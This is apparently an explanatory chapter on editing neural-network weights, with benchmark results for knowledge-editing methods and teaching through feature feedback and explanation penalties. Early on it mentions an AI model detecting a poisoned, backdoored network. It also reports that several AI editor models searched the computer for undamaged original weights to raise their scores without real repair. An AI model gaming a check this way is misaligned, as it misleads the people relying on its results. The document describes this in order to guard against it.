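A language model can edit a network's weights successfully, or judge them correctly, even when its explanation is wrong or missing. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to pick out a small language model that someone had deliberately poisoned during training. Astra found it in all 10 runs by reading the weights, but never identified the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. Astra's repair of Qwen is a similar case. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports that other frontier models have reproduced the repair, so the improvement is well established, but researchers still disagree about whether to describe what Astra did as "native" weight editing.

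Users should therefore trust measured results more than the editor's account of them, and put very little weight on its stated confidence. In Ahmed's audit, Opus reported 70% confidence when it wrongly said that the satellite network classified animals, but only 35% when it correctly named the dataset of cats and dogs.

The measurement has to use examples the editor has not seen. In Faro and colleagues' experiments, three weaker models (Qwen4 Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) often reached 75% recovery on the practice examples but almost never on the hidden ones. An edit can also leave a network worse than the faulty version the editor received. Gemini 4 Neon's average recovery was −11.3% on networks other than language models and image classifiers, so the grower should keep a copy of the original weights.

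That copy should be stored where the editor cannot reach it. Six of the 19 models searched the computer for an undamaged version of the network, in up to 46% of their attempts. They could not find one because Faro and colleagues had stored the originals elsewhere. On a grower's own computer, such a search might succeed, and the editor would then score higher without repairing anything. A complete log of the editor's commands would reveal this. Takehi and colleagues published such logs for all their experiments. According to Maier, a check of all 1,125 model turns confirmed that Astra had used only the tools each experiment allowed.

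## Testing an edit, and the ways edits fail

A grower who cannot read weights can still test an edit by asking the network questions or showing it photographs. Running the quickest tests first saves time, since an edit that fails one needs no further testing.

Suppose tomato pickers use a language model for advice, and somebody edits it to add the fact that Goldcrest, an invented variety, is ripe when yellow. Before the edit, the model predicted that Goldcrest turned red, like most tomatoes.

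| Test | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The edited case | What colour is a ripe Goldcrest? | Yellow |
| 2. Rewordings | How can I tell that a Goldcrest is ready? The same question with the variety's catalogue number | Yellow |
| 3. Cases that should follow | Should I pick this yellow Goldcrest? What colour is the ripe fruit in greenhouse 3, where only Goldcrest grows? | Yes; yellow |
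| 4. Cases that should not change | The ripe colour of other tomatoes, how much water Goldcrest needs, what yellow leaves mean | Same as before |
| 5. General ability | Questions about other crops, ordinary writing | As good as before |
| 6. After more edits | All of the above again | Same as after the first edit |

Tests of an image classifier use new photographs instead of rewordings. The edited classifier should label yellow Goldcrests as ripe in different light, but not a half-yellow tomato of a red variety. The grower has to decide some cases, such as whether an orange Goldcrest is overripe or mislabelled, because the edit does not settle them.

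### Letting the model answer freely

Testing is most developed for edits to facts in language models, but even there the usual test of whether an edit worked is too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 ordinary questions, and used six editing methods to correct the ones a model had answered wrongly. Such methods had succeeded about 96% of the time in published tests, but the average fell to 38.5% when the edited model had to answer as it would in normal use.

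The usual test repeats the exact wording of the edit. It also supplies the correct beginning of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test provides "Wilhelm Conrad" and checks whether the model produces "Röntgen" next. The test cuts the model's answer to the length of the correct one, so "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" counts as "April 1st". It also gives credit for partly matching words.

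The table shows the results on 3,000 of the questions when the researchers removed this help from tests of Llama 3 8B. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. GRACE is a method that stores edits in a separate module.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% |
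| The model writes the whole answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

For three of the four methods, the largest drop came from letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Average success on an older benchmark, ZsRE, also fell to 43.8% under realistic conditions, so harder questions were not the main cause of the low scores.

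More recent methods have not closed the gap. When Guo and colleagues tested their edits to diffusion language models on QAEdit, 32.5% of previously wrong answers became at least partly correct in one model and 44.6% in another.

### Facts that should follow from an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for the third and fourth tests. It contains recent facts and invented changes, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. The table uses one of its examples, an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling. The scores are for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the benchmark's three groups of edits.

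| What the question tests | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include the new sibling's | 35.3% |
| Reaching the fact through another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has the new sibling | 39.1% |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling | 97.6% |
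| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling | 73.3% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same | 39.1% |

These scores leave out questions the model answered incorrectly before the edit and edits that failed on the edited case, so they are low even for edits that would pass a simpler test. Average accuracy across the models and weight-editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%.

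After an edit to a well-known subject, models were less likely to get the edit's logical consequences right. With ROME on the model GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject.

They also examined 200 wrong answers from a LLaMA model edited with ROME. Only 20.5% were the old answer. In 45%, the model declined to answer, for example by writing "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text. So the edit had usually disturbed the related fact.

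Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing. It beat ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA and changed no weights, so it is worth trying first when a language model needs only a few new facts.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to compare RippleEdits scores cautiously. In its run of 100 edits, between 18 and 99 passed the initial check, depending on the model and method. A method that succeeds only on easy edits can therefore score well on the questions that remain after the check.

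*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that combine two to four facts. For example, after an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly before editing, but only 7.4% after editing with ROME. The scoring was generous, since a correct answer to any one of three wordings was enough.

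The edited model could recall every fact in the chain for 84.6% of the questions, but it rarely combined them. Prompting it to reason step by step raised accuracy to 19.9%. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a test that scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately. A grower can do the same with the greenhouse question by also asking which variety grows there and what colour that variety is when ripe.

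### Measuring what should stay the same

Standard tests for side effects ask the edited model a set of questions and compare its answers with a fixed list of correct ones. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried 2,000 such questions from ZsRE on an unedited Llama 3 model and found that its answers matched the list only about 33% of the time. Questions that a model got wrong before an edit can't be used to test whether the edit destroyed knowledge.

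One proposal is to compare the model with itself before and after the edit, for example by measuring the share of unrelated questions for which the most likely next token stays the same. In a test of MEMIT with 2,000 facts, the strength of the term that protects old knowledge was varied by a factor of 10,000. On one benchmark, accuracy against the list stayed between 22.2% and 23.8%, while the share of unchanged tokens fell from 95.4% with the strongest protection to 74.1% with the weakest.

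On ZsRE, the standard score even suggested that editing had improved the answers to unrelated questions:

| Model | Standard score | Most likely next token unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 38.6% | 100% |
| After MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| After AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% |

An answer can start with a different token and still mean the same thing, so these figures may overstate the damage. A person can compare the full answers to check whether the meaning changed.

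### After thousands of edits

A single edit rarely damages a model much, but the damage accumulates over many edits. Yang and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts, one after another, into each of three models. Fine-tuning a small part of the model produced correct free-form answers to 40.5% of the edited questions but preserved only about 9% of unrelated answers. The other methods averaged about 3% on the edited questions, and ROME scored 0.1%. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but gave only about 2% of the new ones, so preserving unrelated answers is weak evidence that an editing method works.

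New edits also damaged earlier ones. When MEMIT inserted 100 facts in five batches, success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added. MEMIT worked best with all facts in one batch, which is a good reason to keep the original weights and a list of every edit. Fine-tuning, by contrast, worked best with one fact at a time.

AlphaEdit should avoid much of this damage because it protects old keys by removing their directions from each change. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

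| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or came from a fault in the evaluation.

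General ability also declined. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

Models already wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, even though their probability scores matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan found a possible fault in the text-generation code, but working around it did not make the edited models coherent, so the cause remains unclear. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of the edited layers, which may be why the planned change does not have its intended effect.

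Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, found that most methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits, while AlphaEdit lasted longest. Their own method, SPHERE, weakens the part of each change ΔW that lies along the main directions of the existing weights:

ΔW′ = ΔW(I − αUUᵀ)

The columns of U are those directions, and α controls how much to weaken changes along them. For example, if U is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, a row of changes (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.25, 0.5). The key (1, 1) then receives a change of 0.75 instead of 1, so protecting old knowledge also weakens the edit.

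SPHERE improved on AlphaEdit's editing scores by 16.41% on average and better preserved performance on four general tasks, including reasoning and question answering. Its editing tests cover the original request, paraphrases, and unrelated or similar subjects, but not chains of facts, so it is unclear whether the model also updates other facts that follow from an edit. The same applies to Kim's editable layer, which did well on similar tests with 10,000 facts.

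### Why edits fail

Part of the problem is overlap between keys. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that correlations between a model's internal representations are the main source of unwanted changes. Small overlaps add up across edits just as they do across active concepts. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and random keys, and the edits push in independent directions, the total disturbance to an unrelated key is about 0.3 times the size of one intended change after 100 edits, about equal to it after 1,000, and about three times as large after 10,000. Real keys are not random, and methods such as MEMIT reduce the overlap. But the same effect can damage earlier edits as well as original knowledge.

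Networks can also have several routes to the same answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on self-repair, in which later layers contribute more after researchers disable an earlier one. Suppose one layer adds 0.8 to the score for "red means ripe" and a later layer adds 0.2. If an editor removes the first contribution and the later layer's contribution rises to 0.7, the score falls only from 1 to 0.7, while someone who looked at the edited layer alone would expect it to fall to 0.2.

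An edited model may give the new answer and still contain the old fact. Holmov and colleagues looked for a set of weights that edits to many facts have in common. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits. The mask set between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer to zero. When they applied it to edits of other facts, the model again assigned the old answer a higher probability than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases. Training could not have put these old answers into the mask, so the edited model must still have contained them.

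The edits seem to work by writing an unusually strong signal that later layers attend to too much, which suppresses the old fact. Applying the mask during editing reduced success from 98% to 38%. Suppression matters most when an edit is meant to remove something, such as private information, because testing the model's answers can miss what remains inside.

Edits may also force an answer without changing the steps that normally lead to it. In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated how probable an answer was at each layer. The probability rose gradually for facts learned in training, but for edited facts it jumped in the middle layers and soon levelled off. If an edit only makes the model produce the word "yellow" after "a ripe Goldcrest is", it may not help the model answer a picker who asks whether to harvest a yellow Goldcrest.

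Jeong and colleagues tried to make edited facts more like learned ones by moving their activations towards the average for known facts with the same answer. On GPT-J, this raised accuracy from 32.4% to 37.0% on questions that require reasoning with the edited fact. The small gain suggests that the edited facts' unusual activations are at most part of the problem.

### Does it matter where a model keeps a fact?

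ROME's developers used causal tracing to find where a model keeps its facts and chose which layer to edit accordingly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this choice helps. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability p each edit achieved:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

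If an edit raises p from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in these scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers were better to edit regardless of where tracing located the fact. The average score was 99% at ROME's usual layer and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. They also found little or no relationship between tracing results and editing success when they used other editing methods or tried to erase a fact.

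In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that the best possible edits at random places in a model could change its behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the edited place normally produces the behaviour.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that some ways of locating facts are more useful than others. It reports that some methods find the parts that turn a fact into an answer in a particular format, so after those parts are edited, a question in another format can still retrieve the fact. Edits to the parts that first look up the fact were more robust to changes in format.

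The two results are compatible. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the new answer appeared, and their paraphrases kept the subject's exact name. An edit to any of many layers may pass that test, while where the edit is made matters more when the question changes form or the goal is to remove a fact. A grower with a convincing account of where the network stores ripeness would still need to test the edit.

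### A checklist for accepting an edit

1. Before the edit, write down test cases and their right answers: the edited case, about 20 rewordings or new photographs, ten cases that should follow, and at least 60 that should not change. Include close relatives of the edited case, and do not show the list to whoever makes the edit.
2. Run the original network on every case. Save its answers and a copy of its weights.
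3. Decide how many failures are acceptable, and which mistakes would be too costly to accept at all.
4. Test the edited network in the form people will actually use. Let it answer without hints, and read each answer to the end.
5. If a case that should follow fails, test the facts it depends on separately.
6. Compare the old and new answers on the cases that should not change. If none of n randomly chosen cases has changed, the true rate could still be about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 cases and 1% for 300.
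7. Try a sample of the network's ordinary work that has nothing to do with the edit.
8. For a language model, check whether putting the rule in the prompt does as well. If it does, leave the weights alone.
9. Repeat the tests after every later batch of edits, including the tests for earlier edits. If an old edit has stopped working, go back to the saved weights.

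## Teaching through examples and corrections instead of editing

A grower can also change the weights through training instead of editing them directly. The grower chooses and labels photographs, points out features that matter, and corrects the network when it gives a right answer for a bad reason. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to fit these examples and corrections. Nobody has to find out where the network represents redness, but the grower needs training data and has to wait for the network to retrain.

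### The expert as teacher

Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, argue that too few people can build machine learning systems, because the work takes deep knowledge of the algorithms. They propose a separate discipline that studies how to make teaching easy and fast for people without that knowledge. In 2020, Ramos and colleagues described interactive machine teaching as a cycle of planning, explaining and reviewing. For the grower, one cycle might look like this:

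1. Break "ripe" into smaller concepts, such as "red" and "green at the stem", and teach each one separately.
2. Choose photographs that show the differences, including borderline cases, and label them.
3. Add features the network should use, such as the average colour around the stem.
4. Retrain, look at the mistakes, and decide what is missing.

The last step depends most on domain knowledge, because the grower may have to think of a feature the network lacks, such as softness.

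Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, would go further and let communities of experts build such systems together, as programmers build open source software. Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching*, add a store of background knowledge that the teacher and the network can use. In their preliminary experiments on sorting texts, teaching systems reduced the teacher's time and the error rate.

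### Marking the features that matter

Someone who labels a document "politics" can also highlight the word "Congress" with little extra effort. Researchers call this feature feedback, and the best evidence that it saves people time comes from studies of text.

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*, had people judge which words were relevant to a topic. People identified more than half of the most useful words, and judging a word took much less time than labelling a document. Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, built DUALIST, a program that lets users label words and documents together and retrains fast enough for interactive use. In user studies, a few minutes of work produced classifiers nearly as good as the best then available.

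Training normally includes a penalty on large weights, and a simple way to use such marks is to reduce that penalty for the marked features. *Learning with feature feedback* (Poulis and Dasgupta, 2017) divides the penalty for each feature the expert has marked by a number c, so the network can rely on those features more easily.

They also prove a limit on how much worse a linear classifier can do on new examples than on its training examples. For a given limit, the number of examples needed is proportional to:

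|x_R|² + |x_o|²/c

Here x_R is the part of an input made up of relevant features, and x_o is the rest. If their squared lengths are 1 and 99, the sum is 100 without marks (c = 1) and about 2 with c = 100, so the same guarantee requires about a fiftieth as many examples. This reduction comes from a worst-case guarantee rather than a measurement, and it assumes that the expert marks every relevant feature and no others.

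Marking a rare word helps classify only a few documents. "Filibuster" is a good sign of politics, but most political articles don't contain it. In a second method, Poulis and Dasgupta therefore count the mark toward the word's whole topic. If the informative topics are equally common, the number of documents to label grows in proportion to the number of informative topics, but only with the logarithm of the total number of topics.

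### How many mistakes a reason can prevent

Dasgupta, Dey and Roberts, in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, studied feedback in which the teacher explains a difference. For example, the learner calls an animal a zebra and shows an earlier zebra as its reason. The teacher replies that the new animal is a horse, because it has no stripes. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the number of mistakes the learner makes depends on how complicated the concept is, not on how many features are available.

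Suppose one of 1,024 yes-or-no features decides whether a fruit is ripe. With labels alone, each mistake may rule out only half of the remaining candidates, so even the best learning method can make 10 mistakes. If the teacher names the deciding feature after the first mistake, the learner can avoid any more.

In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) construct a problem where a learner makes at most one mistake with such feedback, but the number of mistakes has no finite limit without it. With this feedback, the best method makes at most R × M mistakes on concepts made up of R groups, each defined by at most M features. For example, if fruit is ripe when it is red and soft, or yellow and fragrant, there are two groups with two features each, so the method makes at most four mistakes.

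These results assume a teacher who is always right. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) allows for k rounds in which the teacher's feedback breaks the rules, and proves a limit of:

m(m − 1) + mk

for a concept that divides the examples into m groups. With four groups, the limit is 12 mistakes for a perfect teacher and 20 for one who slips twice. However, this depends on the type of concept. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that some problems that are easy with a perfect teacher become much harder with an imperfect one. For these, no method can guarantee that the extra mistakes become negligible over time.

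### Penalising a wrong reason

Labels can only correct a network's wrong answers. If every ripe tomato in a grower's training photographs lies in a blue crate, a network that relies on the crate will still give the right answers, so the grower will have none to correct.

In explanatory interactive learning, the network therefore gives its reason along with its answer. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe a loop with four steps: select an example, explain the prediction, obtain a correction from the user, and revise the network. Many versions revise it with a loss from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*:

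L = error on the labels + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The user sets A_nd to 1 if input d should not matter for example n, and to 0 otherwise. The slope after it measures how much the predicted probabilities ŷ would change if that input changed slightly. The middle term is therefore large when the network relies on an input the user has marked. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights θ.

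An example network has two inputs, redness and crate, with weights of 1 and 0.5. It gives a red tomato in a blue crate (1, 1) log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% chance of being ripe. The answer is right, but a third of the score comes from the crate, so the grower marks the crate as irrelevant. The slope for the crate is (1 − 2 × 0.82) × 0.5 = −0.32, and training adds its square, 0.10, to the loss. The table shows one training step with λ₁ = 1, a step size of 1 and no penalty on large weights.

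| | Weight for redness | Weight for crate |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.5 |
| After a step on the label alone | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| After a step on the label and the correction | 1.09 | 0.18 |

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. A network trained without the loss reached 55% accuracy, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on digits without squares. Using the loss to mark the squares as irrelevant raised accuracy to about the same level as removing them.

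They also measured how much data the marks saved, using pictures of 5 × 5 pixels. One rule that separated the two classes was whether all four corners had the same colour. When everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

This is a very large saving, but the task was unusually favourable. The corners are always in the same place, so one mask fits every picture, while a crate in real photographs needs a new mask for each one. Marks can also raise the amount of data needed. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, the network had to learn a second, harder rule about the top row, and it did worse than a network trained without marks until it had enough pictures.

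When an expert cannot say in advance what evidence a network should use, they can choose among several trained networks. Ross and colleagues train a network, mark whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, and train another. Repeating this produces networks that use different evidence, and the expert picks the one whose evidence makes the most sense.

### Grey cubes

A mask can specify which part of an image a network should use, but not which property of that part. If a heat map highlights a tomato, the network may be using its colour, its shape or both.

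*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced a dataset called CLEVR-Hans to study this problem. Its computer-generated pictures show several simple objects. In the version with three classes, a picture belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the 3,000 training pictures for this class, but it can be any colour in the test pictures.

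They used a two-part model. The first part lists the shape, size, colour, material and position of each object, and the second computes the class from this list. A correction can therefore refer to a named property, as in a concept bottleneck model. The rule "never use grey" sets A to 1 for the entry "grey" of every object in every picture, and the loss of Ross and colleagues then penalises the model for relying on those entries.

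| Model | Correction | Test accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | None | 70.3% |
| Ordinary image network | Masks of the relevant objects in every training picture | 70.8% |
| Model with named properties | None | 81.7% |
| Model with named properties | One rule: never use grey | 83.3% |
| Model with named properties | The full rule for each class | 91.3% |

The single rule raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5% without any new pictures, but overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Since the classes are the same size, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83% on average, apparently as a side effect of the rule. The results also varied considerably from one training run to the next.

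The wording of the rule matters too. Stammer and colleagues introduce the idea with the broader instruction never to focus on colour, which would have been a mistake here because class 3 consists of pictures with a large blue sphere and a small yellow one.

Stammer and colleagues used a simulated user in these experiments, one who always knew the right rule. The first part of the model had also trained on labelled pictures of the same kinds of objects, so the one-rule correction relied on many earlier labels for colour and shape. Masks did help in a version with seven classes, where they raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

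### Imperfect corrections

Friedrich and colleagues compared six correction methods, again with simulated users. The table shows test accuracy for three of them on images of digits, clothing and skin lesions. The digit and clothing images contain misleading grey squares, and some of the skin lesion photographs contain coloured patches.

| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
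| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on the wrong region (Ross and colleagues) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Reward for using the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Extra copies of pictures without the square | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

Every training picture in this experiment came with a correction, but a few dozen corrections were enough for the penalty to stop the network from relying on the squares. Adding altered copies of the pictures took considerably more. The penalty also worked on a network that had already learned to use the squares, so the grower wouldn't have to start again from random weights.

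With the penalty, masks that covered only part of the square raised accuracy on digits by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for masks that covered all of it, so a user's masks can be somewhat imprecise. Another method, CDEP, improved accuracy by about 18 points even with arbitrary masks, so its gain is weak evidence that the user's knowledge helped.

None of the six methods raised accuracy on the skin photographs, though most reduced the model's attention to the patches. Correcting for the patches revealed another confounder, the dark corners of some images.

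The explanations may also improve more than the model does, because the penalty acts on only one way of computing them. Attention to the square in the digit pictures fell from 23% to zero by that measure, but only from 60% to 32% by LIME, a method not used in training. The grower should therefore judge the correction by accuracy on tomatoes outside blue crates, not by a cleaner heat map.

According to *Explanation Navigator* (2026), users also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. In interviews, showing them a more suitable explanation did not reliably change how they read the first one. A grower who misreads a heat map may correct a fault the network does not have.

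### Moving points and editing graphs

Two systems let people make corrections without masks or rules. In the first, Wei, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *SpaceEditing*, display a network's training pictures as points on a map, with similar activations close together. The user drags a misplaced picture to where it belongs, and the network retrains with an extra loss for each picture moved:

max(|m − P|² − |m − N|² + δ, 0)

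Here m is the picture's activations. P combines the activations of nearby pictures with the same label at the new position, and N combines the activations of pictures with other labels at the old position. If the squared distance from m is 4 to P and 1 to N, and the margin δ is 0.5, the loss is 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. The loss reaches zero once the squared distance to P is smaller than the squared distance to N by at least δ.

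An archaeologist with seven years of study spent 45 minutes sorting ancient Chinese bronzes by period, with about 400 training images. Six graduate students new to deep learning did a similar task with photographs of heads facing in different directions. In both cases, the network classified better after retraining with the moves than after retraining without them. But the program highlights wrongly classified pictures and shows roughly where each one's correct class lies, so some of the gain may come from labels the network already had. The archaeologist liked being able to compare bronzes on the map but found it hard to start using the program.

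The second system is closer to editing. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* describes an interface that displays a graph of the four visual concepts a network relies on most for a class. For school buses, one of them was a patch of foliage. The user can replace a concept like this with a better one from a list and change the graph's connections, which represent spatial relationships. This takes about a minute per class.

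Software then trains a second network to follow the edited graphs and distils the result into the original one. For unedited classes, the original network's predictions serve as targets, which limits side effects. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

| Who edited the graphs | Vehicles | All 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| People with a machine learning background | 72.3% | 69.9% |
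| 22 people without one | 71.1% | 69.8% |

People without training in machine learning thus achieved two thirds of the specialists' gain. The minute per class does not include about three hours of computing, and the retraining also used labelled photographs. Repeating the retraining with unedited graphs would show how much of the gain came from people's edits.

### Choosing between teaching and editing

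| | Teaching and correction | Editing weights |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's effort | A minute per class to most of an hour, plus any labelling | Often one example or sentence, plus choosing test cases |
| Computing | Retraining, often for hours | From under a second for a formula to 20 hours for a language model's search |
| Training data | Needed | Often not needed, but most methods need some examples |
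| Side effects | Can appear anywhere, since training may change every weight | Mostly on inputs that resemble the edited one |
| Undoing one change | Delete the correction and retrain | Subtract the change, or restore the saved weights |

Whether the grower edits the network or retrains it, restoring a saved copy of the original undoes everything at once. To undo only the third of ten edits, the grower can subtract that fixed change from the weight matrix, although later edits may have been designed around it. If the ten changes were corrections made through retraining, no separate part of the weights corresponds to the third.

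Editing is better when the training data is unavailable, as with a network someone else built, or when the change is narrow and urgent. A projection can remove a simple confounder from such a network using a few labelled examples.

Teaching is better than editing when the expert can recognise the right answer but cannot state a rule for it, or when the network lacks a feature it needs. It also suits a network that the grower retrains every season, because retraining can erase an edit, while a correction stored with the training data applies again each time. The grower can reuse a rule such as "ignore the crate" without extra work, even if the crates in the new photographs are a different colour, as long as the software can still find and mark them.
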